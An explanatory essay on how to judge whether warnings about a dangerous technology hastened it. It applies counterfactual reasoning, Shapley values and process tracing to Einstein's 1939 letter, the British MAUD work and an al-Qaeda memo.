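# Judging whether warnings actually caused faster development of a technology

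## What does it mean to say a warning sped up a technology?

Critics sometimes accuse people who warn about a dangerous technology of speeding up its development. An official who hears that a device could destroy a city also learns that it would be worth having, especially if an enemy might get it first. The accusation has two main forms.

The older one concerns the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might yield a new kind of bomb and that Germany might be working on one. The United States went on to build the bomb in the Manhattan Project, its wartime weapons programme. Critics of the letter argue that without the scientists' fear of Hitler, the bomb would have been built years later, perhaps well after the war.

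The newer example is the claim that the people most afraid of artificial intelligence helped set up the companies that built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first writers to argue that AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he helped introduce the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

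In both cases, many other factors also encouraged development. Physicists had just discovered fission, and a world war was about to start. Cheaper computing, commercial demand and ordinary scientific ambition drove AI. Whether the warnings added anything depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "sped up" means.

### Warnings and the things people mistake for them

A warning is a public or private statement that a technology could do great harm, including harm from a rival getting it first. Einstein's letter was a warning, and a confidential memo or a popular book could be one too. Three other things often accompany warnings, and people can easily mistake their effects for the effects of the warning.

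A demonstration is a working instance that shows the technology can be built. The bombing of Hiroshima was a demonstration, and after August 1945 no government, including the Soviet one, needed a physicist's argument that an atomic bomb would work. The release of ChatGPT was another. Fortune dates the AI arms race from that release, and a race that began with a product anyone could try is poor evidence that warnings speed up development.

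A warning about a rival's programme is separate from the programme itself, and may be wrong. A government that speeds up because its spies have photographed a rival's reactor is responding to the reactor, but one that speeds up because a scientist has guessed that the reactor exists is responding to the warning, and would do the same if there were no reactor.

Technical work by people who happened to be worried is another case. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, six years before Einstein's letter, and later worked on the first reactor. Any time this work saved was an effect of his physics. To count it as an effect of a warning, one would have to show that some warning drew him into work he would otherwise have left alone.

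### Measuring the speed-up

Acceleration is a difference between two dates:

A = T(without the warning) − T(with the warning)

T is the date of a specific milestone that can be dated, such as the first government money, the first working prototype or the first use. If a prototype appeared in 1950 and would have appeared in 1953 without the warning, T(with) is 1950, T(without) is 1953, and A, the difference between them, is three years. T(with) is on record, but T(without) has to be estimated because it is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing in the past had been different.

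How much a warning sped up a technology depends on which milestone is measured. Suppose a warning wins a laboratory its first grant four years early, but the prototype needs a factory that nobody can finish before 1949. The warning then sped up funding by four years and the prototype by much less, perhaps not at all. A is negative when a warning delays the milestone, for example by frightening off investors or bringing on a moratorium. The same warning can have a positive A for first funding and a negative A for first use if an alarmed government pays for research and then forbids deployment.

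What one imagines removing matters just as much. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have been delayed by several years, and that several countries would then likely have built it. That estimate is for removing a vast industrial project. It applies to Einstein's letter only if the project depended entirely on the letter, but other physicists could have written a similar one. Removing one letter, every warning, or the programme that followed will generally give three different values of A.

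When we imagine history without the warning, the rest of the past should stay as it was. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), held history fixed until just before the event in question and let things run on from there. If we remove the letter of August 1939, German chemists have still split the uranium atom some months earlier. This guards against the common error of concluding that warnings caused research because the two grew together. The discovery of fission prompted both, so they would have grown together even if neither had influenced the other.

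Sometimes a warning only makes faster development more likely, and Lewis's theory also covers such causes. If a warning raised the chance of a crash programme from 30 to 60 per cent, and a crash programme saves four years, the expected acceleration is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years.

All this assumes that the technology would have arrived anyway. If it would never have arrived without the warning, T(without) has no date, and the warning determined whether it arrived rather than when. People are not good at distinguishing the two. In Gong, Hou and colleagues' *Identifying “when” and “whether” causation* (2025), 120 participants watched planes taking off, or strawberries being picked, at a steady rate until an alarm sounded, and then said what had happened. When the alarm had caused extra events, 41 per cent answered correctly and 37 per cent thought that existing events had only come early. Waiting helps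 to distinguish them, because a lull follows the burst if events were only hastened. A second group, who saw the whole timeline at once, recognised hastening far more often (63 per cent against 41) but were hardly better at spotting extra events. A surge of grants after a warning may likewise be extra grants or grants that would have been made later. A first bomb is even harder to judge because it happens only once, so there is no lull to look for.

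### Where the but-for test breaks down

People usually decide whether one event caused another with the but-for test, which courts also use. The first event is a cause if the second would not have happened but for the first. When the test is applied to dates, a warning passes if the milestone would have come at a different time without it, which means that A is not zero.

The test runs into trouble when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a legal example in which two campers each fail to put out a fire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, though either alone would have destroyed it. Without one camper's fire the lodge still burns, so neither fire passes the test and neither camper is held responsible. Similarly, a government may have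 two good reasons to start a programme, each enough by itself, so that it would still have started the programme without one of them.

Pre-emption is a little different because only one of the potential causes produces the effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her. Similarly, a minister might read a scientist's warning on Monday and order a programme that afternoon, when an intelligence report already in the post would have led him to sign the order on Friday. The warning produced the order but brought it forward by only four days.

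The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the but-for test by applying it under altered circumstances, with the back-up removed. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. Unrestricted alterations would make Billy's throw a cause too, so they allow only those that leave the process that actually ran undisturbed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, found a simpler rule, under which we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not change them. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way can't make Billy's throw a cause. In the minister's case, the report prompted no order. If we hold that fixed and remove the warning, there is no programme,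 so the warning was a cause.

The two versions differ in cases of true overdetermination. If two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would burn down the forest, the earlier definition counts each match as a cause. Under the later one, only the pair is a cause, and each match is part of it, because the forest still burns if one match is removed and the other stays lit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the later version.

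A cause in this sense need not have gained any time. Suzy's throw counts as a cause even if the outcome would have come at exactly the same moment without her, so "The warning caused the programme" can be true when A is zero. Halpern and Pearl also offer a way to word claims about timing. In their example, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning sets the forest alight in June. The rain caused the forest to burn in June as opposed to May, though it did not cause the fire itself. Claims of acceleration take the same form, for example that the warning was a cause of a bomb in 1945 as opposed to 1948.

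### Dividing four years between two causes

Suppose a programme would produce its first prototype in 1960 if left alone. Either a warning or a report that a rival has started work would be enough to bring that forward to 1956. If the government receives both, the prototype still appears in 1956, because either one alone would lead the government to spend all the money the programme could use.

Without the warning, the report remains, so the date is still 1956 and the warning's A is zero. Removing only the report gives the same date. The but-for test therefore credits each cause with zero years, although removing both would delay the technology by four. Ferey and Dehez point out that a factor may have contributed even if it was not necessary.

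They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms in random order. The share of cause i is the average of v(P and i) − v(P) over all possible orders of the causes, where P is the set of causes that come before i and v is what a set of causes achieves together.

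Here v is the number of years gained, which is zero with neither cause and four with the warning alone, the report alone, or both. The two causes can come in either order, and whichever comes first adds all four years while the other adds nothing.

| Order | Warning adds | Report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then report | 4 years | 0 years |
| Report, then warning | 0 years | 4 years |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 years | 2 years |

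The shares add up to the four years gained, as Shapley values always do. But the orders are hypothetical, so the warning's share is still two years even if it really did arrive first and prompted the decision by itself.

Zero is how many years later the prototype would have come if this warning alone had been missing. Two years is the warning's share when we divide responsibility for the four years among the causes. That share does not predict what would have happened without the warning, since the prototype does not appear in 1958 in any version of the story. It also does not show how the causes combined, which becomes clear when the total gain stays at four years and only their interaction changes.

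| How the causes combine | Warning alone | Report alone | Both | Warning's but-for effect | Warning's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Each adds its own part | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The case for Shapley values is strongest where every cause is somebody's choice. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first release does all the harm. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so nobody is to blame under the but-for test, whereas the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the blame.

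But a share of the blame is a poor guide for a scientist deciding whether to speak. If the rival's programme will go ahead regardless and set the date by itself, keeping quiet delays nothing, even if the warning's share is two years. The shares also depend on how one counts the causes. Adding commercial demand as a third cause, also sufficient by itself, reduces the warning's share from two years to one and a third, with no change in what happened. Sempere gives the example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders, whose share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he treats the government as ten separate agencies. The but-for difference is the right quantity for the historical question of whether a warning made a technology arrive sooner, so long as one also asks what removing several causes together would have done.

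### Effects that pass through other events

A warning can speed up a programme whose staff never heard of it. Suppose a warning leads country X to start work early, and X tests a weapon in 1951 instead of 1955. Spies from country Y copy the design, and Y tests in 1954. Without the warning, Y would have had nothing to copy until later and would have tested in 1957. The warning therefore sped up Y's programme by three years, indirectly, through X's programme and then espionage.

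Showing that each event in such a chain caused the next does not show that the first made the last happen sooner. Historians often explain events link by link, and Lewis built this approach into his definition of a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known objection. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking let him continue, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to continue. Lewis insisted that it did. Even if he was right, the boulder did not get the hiker home any sooner.

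Warnings can work like the boulder. A warning might lead a government to cut off a laboratory's uranium, but the laboratory finds another supplier and finishes on its original date. The warning caused the change of supplier, and the new supplier made the finish possible, yet A is zero. Even a step that saves time may not bring the final date forward. The spies saved Y's first design team three years, but if a second team was on course for a test in 1954 without any stolen papers, Y's test came no earlier. Working out an indirect effect therefore requires removing the warning, tracing how every later event would have changed, and comparing the date of the final milestone with and without the warning.

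## What evidence can tell a warning's effect from other causes?

We cannot rerun 1939 without Einstein's letter to see when the atomic bomb would have been built. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot experiment have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can compare the case with real cases that lacked the supposed cause, which here means asking how often technologies arrive without warnings. Or they can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. Projects like the atomic bomb are too few and too different for us to learn much about any one of them by comparing them. Most claims about warnings therefore depend on an imagined history, which is only as reliable as the facts and general principles behind it.

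Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by checking for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. For a warning to speed up development, somebody with authority has to hear it, take it seriously and give an order, and the order has to reach people who can do the work. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera points out in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) that a causal chain with three links gives six claims to test: one for each link, one for each pair of neighbouring links and one for the whole chain.

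### Four tests

Van Evera judges a trace by two properties. It is certain if the explanation could hardly be true without it, and unique if no other plausible explanation would account for it.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true but could also exist if it is false, so failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing does not confirm it. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the killing. If he was elsewhere he is innocent, but being there does not make him guilty. For a warning, the test could be whether the official who ordered the programme had heard the warning before giving the order.

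A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that only the explanation being tested would predict, but that may be missing even if the explanation is true. One example would be a private note in which the official tells a colleague that he is acting because of the warning. Finding such a note would strongly support the explanation, but not finding one would weaken it only slightly, since officials often act without writing down why.

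A doubly decisive test looks for a trace that the suspected cause would certainly leave and that nothing else would, such as security camera film of a bank robbery, which identifies the robbers and clears everyone else. Such evidence is rare, though a verbatim record of the only meeting at which a government discussed a programme might come close.

Most evidence is neither certain nor unique, and Van Evera calls such evidence a "straw in the wind". For example, a programme's start three months after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it. Finding such evidence slightly strengthens an explanation and not finding it slightly weakens it, though several pieces pointing the same way can add up. Van Evera uses the Holocaust as an example. If Hitler ordered it, a written order would probably exist. None does, yet historians agree that he gave the order.

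People can agree on what the archives contain and still disagree about what kind of test the evidence provides. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a belligerent meeting with his military leaders, which historians uncovered only in the 1960s. Some of them took it as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often said things he did not mean, so he might have talked that way even without a plot. Similarly, some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines, but no known diary, letter or official file mentions a conspiracy. Sceptics treat this as a failed hoop test, while believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. The political scientist James Mahoney observes that with this much doubt, hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind. Secret weapons programmes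 are especially prone to this problem, because the absence of any reference to a warning is weak evidence if officials had orders to write nothing down.

### Turning the tests into odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, propose giving up the four categories and asking directly how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

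odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | W) ÷ P(evidence | N)

The table restates the four tests with made-up probabilities. W is the hypothesis that the warning helped prompt the decision, and N is the hypothesis that it played no part. P(evidence | W) is the probability of finding the evidence if W is true.

| Test | Chance of the trace under W | Chance of the trace under N | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
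|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 2% | 49 | 0.02 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Failing to find the trace in the hoop test divides the odds by 25, while failing to find the smoking gun barely changes them.

Suppose a historian gives W a 20 per cent chance before opening the files. The odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The files show that the minister read the warning before he signed the order. W therefore passes the hoop test, and the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.96 = 0.49, a probability of 33 per cent. Then the historian finds a private note from the same week in which the minister gives the warning as his reason. The odds become 0.49 × 20 = 9.8, or 91 per cent. If a thorough search had found no note, the probability would have fallen only from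 33 to 28 per cent.

The result is most sensitive to the 1 per cent chance that a minister who had read the warning would cite it privately even though it played no part. If ministers often cite whatever report will impress a colleague, that figure might be 10 per cent. The ratio would then fall from 20 to 2, and the final probability from 91 to 49 per cent. A historian who accepted the original ratios but used a starting probability of only 5 per cent would still end at 67 per cent. Each new ratio also has to take account of the evidence already counted, so a second note copied from the first adds nothing.

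Nobody has measured how often ministers write such notes, so the precision is false. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, still defends the approach, even for researchers who prefer to use the logic informally, without numbers. He cites a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that researchers drawing causal conclusions from case studies already had to make these judgements, and that Bayesian analysis makes them visible. A critic who thinks the 1 per cent is too low can try a higher figure and see how the conclusion changes.

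The hypotheses have to exclude one another, and historical explanations often don't. Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum*, an update to his guide to process tracing, adopts a scheme by Zaks in which rival explanations may be compatible and one may even include the other. For example, a warning and an intelligence report can both lead a minister to act. "The warning mattered" and "the report mattered" are therefore unsuitable as rivals, because evidence for one need not count against the other. Three hypotheses that exclude one another are that the warning alone led him to act, that the report alone did, and that both did.

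### Rebuilding the past without the warning

A 91 per cent chance that the warning helped to prompt the order doesn't measure how much time the warning gained, because the minister might have signed a few days later anyway. Estimating that time requires working out what he would have done without the warning, and political scientists have tried to set rules for this.

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Belkin first ask for a clear statement of what is being changed and which outcome it should affect. Their thought experiments alter one cause at a time, but according to a commentary from the University of Turku, it is hard to hold everything else equal because changing one thing tends to change others.

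Fearon's answer is to change as little as possible and then follow the consequences. He expects this to be easier with a particular policy decision than with something as large as nationalism. Leaders often considered several options, so a historian can imagine them choosing another without rewriting the rest of the period. If a cabinet paper set out a choice between a full programme and another year of laboratory work, the extra year is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the warning, unlike a history in which the cabinet had never heard of the technology.

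A counterfactual argument can fail if the change it imagines would have had other consequences. Before 1914 many European leaders believed that striking first brought enormous advantages, and Van Evera argued that without this "cult of the offensive" the July 1914 crisis would probably have stayed a minor Balkan conflict. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to war in another way. Fearon calls an imagined change "cotenable" with the rest of the story if the other facts could have stayed the same had it happened, and Sagan was in effect denying that this change was cotenable.

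Removing every warning about a technology from the history may also remove the fear behind the warnings. If no scientist had warned that an enemy might build a weapon, perhaps none would have feared it, and some who joined the project out of fear would have stayed away. The project would then have had fewer staff as well as a later start. Removing one letter but keeping the fear changes much less, so the resulting estimate is easier to defend.

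Defenders of a warning sometimes say that somebody was bound to give it. The philosopher Jon Elster objected more generally that it is illegitimate to imagine the absence of something our theories say had to happen. Fearon disagrees, arguing that an inevitable event can still have effects and that the test is whether removing it would also have changed other things that influenced the outcome.

To argue that a warning mattered more than another cause, such as a rival's programme, an analyst has to imagine at least two histories, one with the warning but no programme and one with the reverse, and show that the outcome was more likely in the first. These histories correspond to the "alone" columns in the earlier table of combined causes. The files record only what happened when both causes were present, so an estimate for either alone rests on theory and on what officials were planning before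 the second cause appeared.

Some events change history in ways that offer no general lesson. Fearon discusses Pascal's remark that history would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Even if that is true, her nose did not make the First World War any more likely than countless other possible histories. Similarly, two engineers might meet at a lecture on the dangers of a technology and then found a company that builds it. Without the lecture, the company would not exist, and the technology might have come later. But a lecture on gardening could also have introduced them, so the case gives no reason to expect other warnings to have the same effect.

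### Questions to ask about a warning

These rules and tests suggest five questions to put to any claim that a warning sped something up.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-makers receive it? | It could have influenced them | It had no direct influence |
| Did they act soon afterwards? | Slight support, since the same news may have prompted both | Slight evidence against |
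| Did money, staff or priorities change? | The decision could have saved time | It probably saved none |
| Did they cite it in private at the time? | Strong support | Little harm to the claim, especially if the work was secret |
| Was another cause present? | The programme might have started about then anyway | The gain could be large |

A minister who never saw a warning may have taken advice from someone who had, so the search for evidence that the warning was received has to cover advisers too. Evidence of a change in resources needs a date and an amount, because a government can respond to a warning by setting up a committee that then does nothing for a year.

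The last question is more about the size of the gain than about what prompted the decision. Answering it requires estimating when each of the other causes would have been enough without the warning, as well as listing them. A rival's programme that nobody had yet discovered could not have influenced the minister that week, and commercial demand might have led to the same decision five years later.

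### Why participants are unreliable witnesses

The obvious way to find out why people acted is to ask them. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing. Participants also know things that were never recorded. In 1969 Van Evera wanted to know why few Black people in the rural Deep South had mobilised politically even after the Voting Rights Act. Political scientists blamed apathy, while he suspected that the skill of local organisers mattered most. Black community leaders told him that both theories were doubtful and that people feared white coercion. Further investigation found substantial evidence that the leaders were right.

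He did not rely on the interviews alone, however, and there are good reasons to check testimony about warnings too. People who gave a warning may want credit for seeing the technology first if it later wins a war or makes a fortune, but may prefer to say it was coming anyway if it turns out badly. Levy notes that political leaders use counterfactuals in a similar way, defending a policy by describing the disasters the alternatives would have caused and distancing themselves from policies that failed. An official who says "we had no choice after that warning" is both explaining a decision and excusing it. Lawsuits add another motive, which is one reason to be careful with Elon Musk's testimony about the founding of OpenAI.

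Likelihood ratios show how strongly a person's statement supports the conclusion that a warning had an effect. If 80 per cent of warners whose warnings had an effect would claim credit in a memoir, and 60 per cent of those whose warnings had none would do the same, the claim has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. A statement that embarrasses the speaker usually deserves more weight, because fewer people would make it if it were false.

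Hindsight distorts even honest accounts. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to remember having expected it, and a close decision comes to seem inevitable. An official who remembers a decision that way will underrate the warning's influence on it. Hindsight can also make a warning seem more important than it was. A historian of a successful project looks for its beginning and finds the letter that predicted it, while letters that predicted equally impressive devices are forgotten because nobody built them. A diary entry written before the outcome was known avoids both errors, though its author may still have been trying to impress a colleague.

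### The al-Qaeda memo

An al-Qaeda memo from April 1999 is unusually good evidence of a warning's effect. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, told the group's military commander that they had become aware of a certain class of weapons only because their enemies kept expressing fear of them. The memo was among the contents of two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought while covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and described in The Atlantic in 2004. The computers had been stolen from al-Qaeda, according to ArtsJournal (2004), and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them, according to *al-Qaeda's TPS Reports*, a post on the blog kottke.org.

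The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an attention hazard in *Information Hazards*. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them narrows the search even if every fact about it is already published.

The memo does well on most of the five questions. Harmouch (2026) describes al-Zawahiri as overseeing some of the group's work on such weapons, so he was a decision-maker, and by his own account the warnings had reached him. A small programme with a budget of a few thousand dollars began within weeks. He cited the warnings in a private message to a colleague and had no reason to think a journalist would ever read it.

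The memo is strong evidence that warnings helped to start the effort, because it makes the unflattering admission that the writer's own side had overlooked the weapons until the enemy pointed them out. The writer may have been making a sales pitch, since an enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for developing it, but he would hardly have needed to include that admission if he were inventing a reason to start work.

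Other causes were also present. Harmouch writes that the group's leaders had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years and felt obliged to get them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled programme elsewhere may have led them to turn to a new kind of weapon around 1999. A group with that ambition might have reached the same idea later without the warnings. It is also unclear which warnings to imagine away when judging their effect. Al-Zawahiri was responding to repeated statements by many people, so removing a single speech would probably have changed nothing. Removing all of them means imagining Western governments that were unconcerned about these weapons or kept their concern secret, and such governments might also have prepared differently for an attack.

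The memo is not evidence that a working weapon arrived sooner. The Jamestown Foundation judges that by 2001 neither the nuclear nor the chemical programme was advanced enough to provide a credible deterrent. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's attempt to find out what the group had, later drew up a timeline of such efforts in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. In a passage quoted in Never Yet Melted's *Former WMD Chief's Report* (2010), he wrote that one likely reason no attack with these weapons had followed was that the response to the attacks of September 2001 had disrupted the programmes. Because of the disruption, we cannot conclude from the lack of a finished weapon that the warnings saved no time, and we have no completion date from which to calculate a gain. The effort does have a start date, which the warnings probably brought forward, but nobody can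 estimate from the memo by how much.

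## Did fear of a German bomb bring forward the American one?

Unlike al-Qaeda's weapon, the American atomic bomb has a completion date. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939, but the Manhattan Project began only in 1942. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* repeats the popular account that the letter "led to the Manhattan Project", but much of what connects the two happened in England.

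### What the letter achieved

In July 1939 Szilard realised that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. According to Szilard (1960), in *America 1938 through November 1940*, he first approached Einstein because he wanted to stop the Belgians from unknowingly selling Germany uranium from the Congo. The plan grew into a letter to the President, dated 2 August.

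Einstein wrote that a chain reaction now looked almost certain and that powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Only the last paragraph of his letter gave evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

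His requests were modest. In the text that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, look for a supply of ore and help university laboratories find money from private donors. He did not propose a programme to build a bomb.

Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, delivered the letter on 11 October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal that day but persuaded over breakfast the next morning. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate the information because it was so important. The board, called the Advisory Committee on Uranium and headed by Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, met two days later.

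The evidence that the letter led to the committee is strong. Roosevelt heard the warning, acted within days and gave it as his reason. A courteous reply alone would probably have flattered Einstein, the world's most famous physicist, but an earlier approach without his name had achieved very little. In March 1939 the physicist George Pegram had arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to brief the Navy. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep in touch.

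The evidence that the committee led to the bomb is much weaker. Its first report, on 1 November, recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first government money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. Szilard recalled that he and his colleagues had wanted official recognition to help them raise private funds, and that the $6,000 resulted from a "comedy of errors" at the first meeting. By his account, between June 1939 and April 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible.

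Szilard then tried to pressure the government by sending a journal a paper on how to set up a chain reaction. Einstein wrote that the paper would be published if the government was not interested. The committee met again and asked Szilard to withhold the paper. Later that year Briggs dissolved a new technical subcommittee at its first meeting. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who had not been American citizens for long. Szilard says that this halted uranium work for another six months. He was writing two decades later about officials who had frustrated him, but the spending figures support his account.

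Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending at about $15 million in the first three years of government involvement and about $1.8 billion in the last three. He counts the last three years from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves was appointed to lead the project. The United States was already at war for nine months of the first period, so even $15 million overstates the spending that resulted from the letter. The original $6,000 was about one dollar in every 300,000 that the programme eventually spent.

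A small early grant can still save time if it pays for something on a project's critical path, the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. This one paid for graphite for Fermi and Szilard's "pile", an early reactor, and reactors turned out to be the way to make plutonium. But the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that the Americans separated in other plants. The plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later. If the pile had been a few months late, the Hiroshima bomb might still have been ready on time, because the pile was not on its critical path. A late pile would have been more likely to delay the first test, in July 1945, which used plutonium. However, the two routes were not completely separate. Ord notes that reactors also helped physicists understand uranium well enough to build the Hiroshima bomb.

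### The calculation in Birmingham

Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, had published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, the smallest amount that will explode, or 13 tons with a casing that reflects neutrons back. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) gives a figure of about one pound.

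The difference came partly from the purity of the uranium and partly from the speed of the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so physicists thought of using them. But a bomb that relied on them would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Fast neutrons can split enough of it in time. According to Ord, the American programme failed to consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained it.

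Frisch and Peierls also warned that Germany might be developing such a bomb. They had no information that it was, but thought it "quite conceivable" because all the theoretical data were in print. They argued that no shelter would protect people from the bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one, so they urged the government to start production as soon as possible. They also saw that their own warning could speed up the German work, and asked for secrecy because a rumour might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines".

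The British government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. They began with "more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 they had concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee, 1941). They estimated that a plant costing £5 million could make three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They greatly underestimated the cost, since the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much, but they had described a weapon that an aircraft could carry and that might be ready before the war ended.

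Accounts of how the report was received in Washington differ. Ord writes that Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, about the British results, and the two men lobbied for a larger effort. But Gosling writes that Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had a draft of the report by the middle of July. Oliphant may well have saved time by winning over Lawrence and others, but the two administrators who mattered most did not depend on him to learn what the British had found.

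Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, who told him to move as quickly as possible but to seek permission before going beyond research and development. An American review confirmed the main British conclusions in November, and Roosevelt returned it with his approval on 19 January 1942. By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States was also at war with Germany, which gave Roosevelt another reason to spend money on weapons. In March he wrote that time was "very much of the essence".

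### Warning or finding?

Each of these documents contains both a warning about a rival and a technical judgement about what was possible. The table separates the two and adds a May 1941 American report by a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton.

| Document | Warning | Technical judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Germany may be working on uranium | A bomb is conceivable, but perhaps too heavy to fly | A committee and $6,000 |
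| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Germany may be developing this bomb | A pound of uranium-235 is enough | The MAUD Committee |
| Compton, May 1941 | The first nation to control fission will gain a growing advantage | No bomb before 1945 | Another review |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Germany is collecting heavy water, and any capable physicist could think of the same method | 25 pounds is enough, and the first material could be ready in 1943 | Bush goes to Roosevelt |

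The contrast between May and July 1941 is the best evidence about whether warnings or the prospect of a usable bomb persuaded the Americans. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* argued that gaining the lead was important because the struggle might last a decade or more. That spring, Compton's brother Karl also forwarded Bush a warning that Germany was undoubtedly making progress and that Briggs was too slow. But the panel discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons and could not promise one in time for the war. This disappointed Bush, as did a second review he ordered from an engineering standpoint. The British draft arrived in July, and within three months Bush met with the President.

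Between May and July, Bush learned a great deal about bombs but little new about Germany. The comparison isn't perfect, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June and American entry into the war was coming closer.

Conant's change of mind fits the same explanation. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said in September 1941 that he had argued for shelving the uranium project until after the war. Now that he had seen plans for a definite weapon, he said, "we must do it first". A possible rival had not been enough to win his support, but once he believed the bomb would work, the rival became his reason for hurrying. This resembles the earlier example in which both causes are necessary.

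However, the finding might have been enough by itself. A country at war has an obvious use for a decisive weapon even if its enemy cannot build one. The MAUD Committee wrote one short paragraph about Germany and far more about the damage a bomb would do. It also argued that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

Fear probably mattered more at the start of the British work. Frisch later said he kept pursuing the idea because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably thought of it too. People who helped create a terrible weapon have a motive to remember it that way, but he and Peierls gave the same reason in 1940.

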